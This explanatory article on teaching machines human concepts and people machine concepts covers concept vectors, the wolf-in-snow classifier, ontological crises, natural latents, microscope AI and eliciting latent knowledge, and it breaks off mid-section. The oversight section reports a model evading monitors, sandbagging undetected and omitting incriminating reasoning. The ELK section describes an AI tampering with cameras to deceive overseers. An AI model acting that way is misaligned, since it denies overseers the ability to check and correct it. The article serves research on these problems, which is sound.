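# Bidirectional alignment between human and machine concepts

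## What it means for people and machines to share concepts

Bidirectional alignment of concepts is the research aim of teaching machines the concepts that people use and helping people learn concepts that machines have formed. It belongs to the field of artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, which tries to get AI systems to reliably do what people want. Work in that field has mostly adjusted the machine and not the person. The case for also helping people learn machine concepts starts from the observation that a trained system may categorize the world differently from its users. An instruction in ordinary words can then produce the wrong result even when the person giving it knows exactly what they want, and the person can misunderstand the system's explanations.

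*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person or program that grasps what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. A concept doesn't need a name to meet this definition. The test is whether a learner who lacks the concept gets better at the task after being taught it.

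### A wolf detector that learned snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

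An existing network, Google's Inception, turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, the activations of one of its layers, and the classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies using those lists. Such a list is a representation, an internal pattern in a network's activations or in a brain that stands for an input. People looking at the photographs also form representations, and they use them to group a husky in snow with other huskies, whereas the classifier groups it with wolves. Concept alignment means making two parties' concepts agree well enough that both apply the same word to the same cases. By that standard, the classifier and its users do not share the concept "wolf", although they agreed on all 20 training pictures.

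If a representation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, a concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave a simple recipe for finding one. To look for snow, an analyst would collect some photographs of snow (30 images from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments) and a second set of random photographs, run both sets through the network, and record the activations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the snow side, is the concept vector $v$. The next step is to work out how much the network's score for "wolf" would change if the activations moved a little way in that direction:

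$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and $h$ is the score that the rest of the network computes from them. A positive $S$ means that more snow pushes the photograph towards "wolf". The fraction of wolf photographs with a positive $S$ then summarises how the concept bears on the whole class. (Kim and colleagues' own running example is stripes and zebras. The wolf detector would be an unusually easy case: it is linear in the layer's activations, so $S$ would be the same for every picture and the fraction could only come out as 0 or 1.)

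The method returns a vector for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. A concept vector also captures whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues built one from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The method also assumes that concepts lie along straight directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts that a network encodes in some other way.

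### Two overlapping sets

Kim and colleagues described people and networks as working in two different spaces, with an interpretation as a mapping from the machine's space into the human one. Been Kim, the paper's first author and a researcher at Google DeepMind, later drew a simpler picture of two overlapping circles. Circle H holds the concepts people have, and circle M holds the concepts a machine has. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the picture and dates it to 2022.

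The overlap contains the concepts that people and machines share. Chess players think about king safety, for instance, and researchers have found correlates of king safety inside chess engines. The rest of the human circle, written H−M, contains concepts that only people have. For the detector trained on snow, "wolf" is one of these. The remaining region, M−H, contains concepts that only machines have, and the standard example comes from the board game Go.

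In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both the commentators and Lee, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. Kim used the match as an example in a 2022 keynote, covered in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), and again in a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023). In the later talk, Kim says that Go players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, in pages of detail, but do not quite understand how to generalise it. Under the definition of a concept as reusable knowledge, a player who can justify move 37 but gets no help from it in the next unfamiliar position has not learned a concept from it.

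Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo may have had a concept behind the move. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, a new way of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. They group the last two as superhuman knowledge. A single surprising move could come from any of the three, and if calculation alone produced it, there may be no compact idea to teach. Move 37 shows what a machine-only concept would look like from the outside, but evidence that such concepts exist has to come from elsewhere, such as the study in which Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters.

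The boundaries between human and machine concepts are also less sharp than the circles show. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts that seem to fall in the overlap will differ between people and machines when examined carefully. A network's concept of sentiment, or of high-quality code, is close to the human one but not the same. The wolf detector is a small example, since even its "snow" includes any pale strip along the bottom of a photograph.

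H also varies between groups of people. Kim gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means a non-romantic affection somewhere between liking and love that only grows with time. It is a human concept, yet someone from elsewhere would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to have it. Whether a machine's concept counts as new therefore depends on which people it is compared with, which is one reason Schut and colleagues chose world-class chess players.

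### Changing the machine, or changing what people know

The two outer regions suggest two research goals. One is to change the machine so that human-only concepts move into the overlap. For the wolf detector, this might mean retraining on photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow until it applies the word "wolf" only to wolves. The other is to teach people machine-only concepts, so that these move into the overlap too. The abstract of Kim's 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, describes the ultimate goal as "a language that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". Hewitt and colleagues treat both goals as a single communication problem and propose new words, some to carry human concepts to machines and others to carry machine concepts to people.

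Both goals differ from value alignment, which concerns what a system ought to do. Kim splits value alignment into a technical question (how can engineers encode values in a system?) and a normative one (which values?). Concepts matter to value alignment because people state their values in terms of them. Suppose a park service installs the snow-trained detector to find and protect wolves. The goal is good and the system pursues it, but it will mistake huskies in the snow for wolves and miss a wolf on bare rock. A poacher's detector might have a flawless concept of a wolf and still serve a bad goal. Kim claims only that alignment would be easier, though still not easy, if M and H were identical. Some researchers go further and argue that concepts must be aligned before values can be.

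Helping people learn machine concepts also differs from ordinary explanation, which restates a machine's behaviour in terms that people already have. Ordinary explanation can work very well. The researchers who built the wolf detector showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the detector and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. The researchers then showed the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts of each image that led to the prediction. After that, 3 students trusted the detector and 25 mentioned the snow. The study was small but the effect was large, and the students needed no new concept, because they already knew what snow was.

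The difficulty arises when a system relies on something its users have no concept for. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, has tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap, with limited success. Kim makes the same complaint in a talk and blames this approach for the poor record of feature attribution, a family of methods that score each pixel's influence on a prediction. In 2018 Kim and collaborators found that attribution maps from a trained network were virtually indistinguishable from maps of the same network with its weights randomised. They later proved that, for a broad class of these methods, a score of zero does not show that the prediction ignores the pixel.

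These faults are serious, but they are weak evidence for a gap in concepts. Kim's remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the network and then sample its outputs around the input in question, which doesn't require anyone to learn a new concept. A limit of the 2017 recipe for concept vectors is better evidence. The analyst supplies the examples, so the method can test whether a network is sensitive to snow or stripes but cannot find a concept the analyst never thought of.

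### The wider use of "bidirectional alignment"

The phrase "bidirectional alignment" also has a broader and partly older use, in which the two sides need not exchange any concepts. In an early example from robotics, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had 135 people each command three robot scouts in a game, looking for a safe path across an unknown map. Four goals competed: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander knew how much each counted. The scouts proposed moves, the commander accepted or rejected them, and the scouts updated their estimate of the commander's priorities. In two of the three groups, the scouts also gave reasons, either brief or full.

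Yuan and colleagues measured alignment both ways, with a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the scouts' estimates and the commander's true priorities reached 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The commanders' understanding of the scouts improved over the game only in the two groups that received explanations. Information therefore flowed in both directions, but the commander's priorities were the fixed target throughout, and both sides had the same four goals from the start. The commanders already understood these goals and learned only how the scouts currently weighed them.

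The phrase now covers much more than robots. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed research on alignment from January 2019 to January 2024, starting with 34,213 publications and keeping 411. They use the term for two linked processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means building human specifications into the training, steering and customising of AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means supporting people as they adapt to it in thought and behaviour. Four research questions organise the review, two for each direction:

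- Which human values do alignment researchers study, and how do people specify them?
- How can developers build those values into AI?
- How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI?
- How do people and society change their behaviour in response to it?

*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that researchers have neglected the human direction. The group also presented *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) at a conference on human-computer interaction.

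Very little of this human direction concerns learning new concepts. Shen and colleagues' third question covers AI literacy, training courses, explanations, trust and reliance, and auditing, all ways of learning to use or judge AI. The fourth covers collaboration, effects on work and education, and regulation. Two categories under the fourth question come closer to teaching people new concepts. "Reciprocal learning" covers people and AI systems exchanging knowledge, and "AI tutoring" covers systems that teach people. But the skills that Shen and colleagues name there, such as programming and public speaking, are ones that other people could teach.

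The scope of the 2024 review partly explains its count of studies on machine-only concepts. The review took values as the goal of alignment and examined what models produce, leaving out intermediate representations, where a search for such concepts would begin. Its count therefore doesn't measure how much work on them exists. The review does report that most studies of collaboration cast the AI as an assistant less capable than the person using it, and a system in that role is an unlikely source of new ideas. It lists learning from more advanced AI as a direction for future research.

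## Arguments for teaching machines human concepts

The three main arguments for moving machines toward human concepts concern how people state their values, what happens to a goal when a system revises its model of the world, and what people need to check a system's work. They support giving machines a working understanding of human concepts, but they do not establish that machines should have only those concepts.

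### Values are stated in concepts

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the most general argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. People state values, rules and goals using concepts such as "pedestrian" or "fair share".
2. An AI system can apply the same word to a different set of cases.
3. A system that follows a rule containing that word will then follow it for the wrong cases.
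4. So people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values.

Rane and colleagues' most serious example is a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of crossing a street outside a crosswalk. Such a car could obey the rule "always yield to pedestrians" for everything it classed as a pedestrian and still hit this person. Rewording the rule would not help unless the system's category of pedestrian also changed.

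As another example, young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will believe that the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may both want equal shares, but they will still disagree about who got more, because only the adult has a concept of volume.

The juice example also shows a weakness in the argument. An adult who knows how children judge quantity can predict the complaint and avoid it by using two identical glasses, without starting to believe that tall glasses hold more. "Align" in the conclusion could mean that the system adopts a person's concept or only that it has an accurate model of that concept, and the example supports only the second meaning.

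### Modelling a concept without adopting it

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023), an earlier and more formal paper, also supports the weaker reading. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone values from their actions. In its example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a local bakery to a fast-food chain. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. Alice does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

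The standard method makes this mistake because it considers only Alice's rewards $R$. It asks which rewards best explain her route $\zeta$, given how the world really works, $T$:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, T)\,P(R)$$

Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, $\tilde{T}$, for how Alice takes the world to work, and infer both together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

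They also give an upper limit on how far apart the two methods' performance on the real task can be:

$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The last term is the largest mismatch between the real world and Alice's version of it, over all situations $s$ and actions $a$. The largest reward is $|R|^{\max}$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can in principle do a lot of damage when future rewards have a high weight. The formula describes the worst case and doesn't predict the usual error.

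To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in three small mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. In the hardest scenario, a walker who preferred the pink goal and missed the shortcuts could reach it in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for the yellow goal. The joint method correctly inferred pink, as did 70% of the 100 human participants, who scored 98% or 99% in the three easier scenarios. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might miss the shortcuts and think a goal was out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. The researchers also made the simulation easier by building in the one feature that walkers might overlook. They accept that real settings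 have countless such features.

The successful observer used both the real map and Alice's. If engineers had replaced the real map with hers, the observer could never have told her about the unlocked building. This partly answers the objection that human concepts are sometimes wrong, because a system can use a person's mistaken concept to interpret what they want and a better one to help them get it.

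### Gavagai, and whether behaviour is enough

Rane and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that checking whether a system uses a word correctly cannot settle whether it has the concept right. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when a rabbit is there and no when the animal is an owl.

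"Undetached rabbit part" fits the same answers as "rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The linguist might point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour the whole rabbit, but the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes fits rabbit parts just as well.

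Rane and colleagues conclude that people should judge mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure, because performance in language is not enough. Quine himself, however, held that the facts about meaning go no further than observable behaviour, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. On his view, if behaviour leaves several translations open, no hidden structure makes one of them correct. Many philosophers disagree. Noam Chomsky, for example, objected that translation suffers only from the shortage of evidence that affects every science. Rane and colleagues may well be right about structure, but they need an argument that Quine does not supply.

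The ambiguity of "gavagai" probably doesn't matter for practical purposes. "There is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached rabbit part" are true in exactly the same situations, so a robot told to stop whenever it sees gavagai would behave identically on either reading. Quine accepted that translation works in practice. A mismatch matters in practice when it leads to wrong answers on new cases, as the wolf detector's does.

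Testing can't rule out this kind of mismatch, because there are too many cases. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use tiny images to make the point. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible settings, about $10^{30}$, so nobody can check a person's predictions of a model against all of them. They conclude that a user's ability to predict a model's outputs is essential to understanding it but not enough. They also require the words in a translation to pick out the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. (Quine would reply that this takes for granted an agreed list of objects.)

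*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that tests designed for people are valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A few exam questions can show that a student has grasped a concept, because students tend to go wrong in familiar ways. A model that goes wrong in other ways can answer the same questions correctly without grasping the concept. The paper reports high rates of this failure for literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, even among models that did well on ordinary benchmarks. Those models are now more than a year old, so the rates may have changed, but the point about exams still holds.

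Internal structure therefore matters as evidence of how a system will apply a word to untested cases. This reading also fits the stated goal of Rane and colleagues, who want conversation with AI systems to be "functionally equivalent" to conversation between people.

A system can represent a human concept without acting on it, so examining its internal representations isn't enough either. A car's network might contain a clear concept vector for "pedestrian" that has no effect on the brakes. Rane and colleagues accept that matching representations do not guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do. Convincing evidence would have to include a test of whether the representation affects behaviour, such as changing it and seeing whether the car responds differently. Even then, shared concepts would be at most a precondition for shared values, as with the poacher's wolf detector.

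### Whose concepts count

People's concepts differ too, as the example of *jeong* showed. Rane and colleagues point out that even the word "apple" makes one person think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one. They propose holding machines to the understanding we could expect of a reasonable person. Cognitive scientists would find out how much understanding people share, and systems would sort out the remaining differences in conversation, as people do.

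Aligning concepts before values seems workable for concepts like "apple". It is much harder for "democracy" or "fair", because arguing about what counts as fair is a large part of arguing about values. Rane and colleagues recognise that concepts such as love and democracy are difficult even between people, and hope that a shared grounding in experience will help start the discussion. But an engineer who builds one group's concept of fairness into a system has already taken a side, so nobody can finish aligning concepts like these before turning to values.

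### When the system's model of the world changes

A system that keeps learning may also change its concepts after people have given it a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) assumes that a programmer defines the goal using the states or objects in the system's model of the world, which he calls its ontology. A powerful system will at some point upgrade or replace that model, and if the new one has nothing that corresponds to the old terms, the goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

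His first example is a system that models the world using only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its model becomes a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how the system should score a given state.

De Blanc also works through a much smaller case. A robot's model contains a corridor of four squares. The robot can move left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares, and it needs a value for each of them. De Blanc's method looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new square $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old square $o$. The new value is then an average of the old ones:

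$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

A program finds the map by adjusting translations in both directions until each model reproduces the other's predictions about movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The second and third columns below give de Blanc's result. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

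| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal transfers perfectly. With the other goal, the robot would head for new square 4, which is one step from the right end, as old square 3 was. That is correct if the designer wanted the robot next to the end. But old square 3 was also two steps from the left end. If the designer chose it because there was a charging point two steps from the left, the robot should go to new square 3. The correct square depends on what the designer had in mind, so the two models alone can't determine it.

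The best reason in the example for teaching machines human concepts is that the concepts still apply when the map changes. A system that has learned "next to the charging point" can find the right square on the new map, while one that has learned only which square to stand on has nothing to guide it.

De Blanc considers defining goals entirely in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world itself, and a system might manipulate its readings. He calls his own method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. An ontological crisis in this exact form can occur only if a goal is written explicitly over the states of a model, and today's language models don't have such a goal. De Blanc notes that people face ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. If people revise their concepts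 and still value things, a system tied permanently to their present concepts could become outdated.

### Pointing at things people only infer

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a similar difficulty in matching a machine's model to a person's. People care about latent variables in their models of the world, which are things they infer but never directly observe, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. From these rankings, the system could wrongly learn that people want massacres kept out of the news.

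To avoid this, the system has to aim at what the person values, not at the person's estimate of it, and Wentworth sees a dilemma here. If the system uses the person's model of the world, it will make the person's mistakes. If it uses its own, that model may not include what the person values. "Tree" is a fairly safe concept because trees share a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. But someone might care about the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, improving the machine's model won't reveal any, and Wentworth's essay leaves open what the system should do instead. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that this framing assumes developers will try to get a machine to learn human values.

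Wentworth later found a partial answer for concepts that are more like trees than ghosts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. They prove that Alice's variable $\Lambda$ must be recoverable from whatever variable Bob uses if it meets two conditions:

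- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Bob's variable has to meet this condition too.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of it. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. Bob's variable has to account for everything the chunks have in common, so it must contain the temperature, whatever he calls it. The proof also works in reverse. Bob could use the full state of one chunk as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be recovered from each chunk alone.

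This is encouraging because temperature was de Blanc's example of a goal at risk. A system whose goal refers to the quantity that the chunks share, and not to the motion of atoms, has a better chance of keeping that goal when the physics changes. The result tolerates small errors in the conditions, but natural latents do not always exist. Alice and Bob must also agree in their predictions about the observations, and a person and a far better-informed machine may not. The theorem shows only that the information is somewhere in Bob's model, so someone still has to find it and get Bob to act on it. It also doesn't settle how often human and machine concepts converge without anyone's effort, which is an empirical question.

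### Reasoning that people can read

The argument from oversight starts from what people need in order to supervise a system:

1. People need to check what AI systems are doing and why, especially as the systems act with more autonomy.
2. With current language models, they do this partly by reading the chain of thought, the text that a model generates while it works on a task.
3. Reading it helps only if the text includes the considerations that drive the model's actions, and if the words mean what readers think they mean.
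4. So developers should keep models' reasoning in terms that people can read.

This kind of checking became harder with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents, as Gizmodo recalled in its coverage of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when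 asked to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Even so, OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

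These findings are good evidence that readable reasoning can decline from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence of a gap between human and machine concepts. OpenAI describes a model that can leave things out of its reasoning, which a model could do even if it shared every human concept. Teaching Astra what people mean by "sabotage" would not make it mention sabotage in its reasoning. Getting a system to report what it knows is a separate problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

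Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If reasoning moves from text into activations, people can check it only by translating those activations into concepts they have.

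That translation can lose information, as in de Blanc's example of a robot in a corridor. Suppose the robot's model has five squares and its operator still believes there are four. When the robot stands on the middle square, its own model gives the position exactly, but the best report in the operator's terms is "square 2 or square 3, about equally likely". Translating this report back into the five-square model, using de Blanc's figures, gives the middle square a probability of only 0.28 and each of its neighbours about 0.36. The operator would probably think the robot was unsure where it was, when the actual problem is that the operator's model is missing a square. The same translation loses nothing at either end of the corridor.

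Forcing machine knowledge into human categories can hide the part that people lack, while everything they read looks familiar. Rane and colleagues accept that moves like AlphaGo's may be highly desirable where people want innovation and discovery, and they press for human-like behaviour mainly in systems that work among people, such as self-driving cars. But a self-driving car may also rely on a distinction that its operators have never drawn, and they would have to learn it before they could understand a report about it.

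## Arguments for people learning machine concepts, and for doing both

The recipe for concept vectors can test only for concepts that an analyst has already thought of. Both Hewitt and colleagues and Schut and colleagues argue from this limit that research confined to human concepts will miss whatever a machine has learned that people haven't, and that people should try to learn some of it.

### What human words leave out

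Schut and colleagues want this knowledge partly because it would be useful. A system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors is already valuable, but doctors who understood the reasons behind its diagnoses could combine them with their own experience and perhaps make new discoveries. Schut and colleagues also want a future in which "human agency and capability do not come second". In their view, studying machines through familiar ideas won't be enough. Chess analysts who studied AlphaZero's games by hand noticed that it often advances the pawns at the edges of the board. The pattern is real, but the analysts could find only patterns they already knew how to describe.

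Differing concepts are one of three problems that Hewitt and colleagues see in understanding AI systems. Another is finding the right level of detail. A network's full list of calculations describes its behaviour exactly, yet nobody understands the network by reading it. Similarly, biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that the map isn't enough to explain the worm. At the other extreme, any chess player can follow theSentence "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage", but it is too vague to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. Hewitt and colleagues look for concepts between these extremes, and they think ordinary words show roughly where to find them. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be much use, and "thing"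 is too general to convey much.

The remaining problem is confirmation bias, since researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks and may be too quick to see them. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked fairly well whether a piece of text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, where M stands for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They also ask why safety teams at AI companies weren't using a concept of safety in training if researchers had really found one inside models. That is weaker evidence, because a concept could be real and still be less useful in training than better data.

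Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long enough description in existing words may convey any concept, but they doubt that people could work with it. A person without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming a machine concept once people have found it, though Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name doesn't teach anyone what it means.

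They also expect the machine-only region to grow as systems become more capable, because a superhuman system can by definition do something people don't yet know how to do. This shows that the gap in ability will grow, but the gap in concepts may not grow with it. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication, and nobody needs a new concept to understand how it works. Some researchers expect the opposite, that human and machine concepts will converge as models get larger.

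### Reading a model without letting it act

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had a more specific reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but cautioned that this was his own interpretation. On this account, weak models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. Stronger models have clearer concepts, and Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought that people with enough AI help might be able to keep interpreting them. The comparison between InceptionV1 and AlexNet gives some support to the prediction that concepts first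 become clearer, but none to the prediction that they later become alien.

Olah also proposed microscope AI, which his colleague Nick Cammarata named. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. They use that knowledge to make their own decisions, and the model itself never acts. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a check that the model isn't performing optimisation, meaning a search for ways to reach some goal. Olah compared microscope AI with the ordinary use of Google Translate. An ordinary user gets a translation, whereas a microscope would give linguists access to everything about language that is implicit in the network.

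This arrangement is safer because nobody deploys anything like an agent, and people can examine a concept before they rely on it. Biologists who looked inside the wolf detector for knowledge about wolves would find that it had learned to detect snow, and they would discard it before its errors caused harm.

The drawback of microscope AI is that people have to understand what the model has learned. Olah believed researchers could in principle translate a whole network into human-readable code, but thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A rival who let the model act would get results much sooner. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and Hubinger's overview calls performance one of the proposal's biggest sticking points. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still expresses hope that microscope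 AI will yield scientific insights, though it reports that interpretability has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. Microscope AI looks more promising in science, where an answer that takes years can still be worth having, than as a substitute for AI agents.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider the harder case, in which a system does act and people can't follow what it is doing. In their example, an AI system operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

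Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the video keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The problem is getting that information out of the predictor.

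An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on cases simple enough for them to judge, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor's own model implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
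- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so the training data can't separate them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator will score better because it copies those mistakes. Once the system finds a trick that people can't detect, the translator will report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator will report that it is safe.

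The direct translator answers in terms that people already have, such as "diamond" and "room". Someone who hears that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding the trick. This seriously challenges the case for learning machine concepts, because it suggests that overseers may need only honest answers to ordinary questions. Christiano and colleagues wrote the original report at the Alignment Research Center. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, has a similarly narrow aim, which is to find a way to tell a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

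Christiano and colleagues considered teaching people because nobody knew how to guarantee the honest reporter. They first considered making the training cases harder. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened and can supply the right label. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get some answers wrong.

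A better simulator could still pass by reasoning like an extremely thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would fail only when the AI system used an attack that no person could have thought of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. People would have to learn that fact to produce training labels for such a case.

### Whether people could keep up

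The next strategy is therefore to have AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to extend their understanding, from reading a book to running experiments. Assistants would speed this up, and better-informed people could then label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest.

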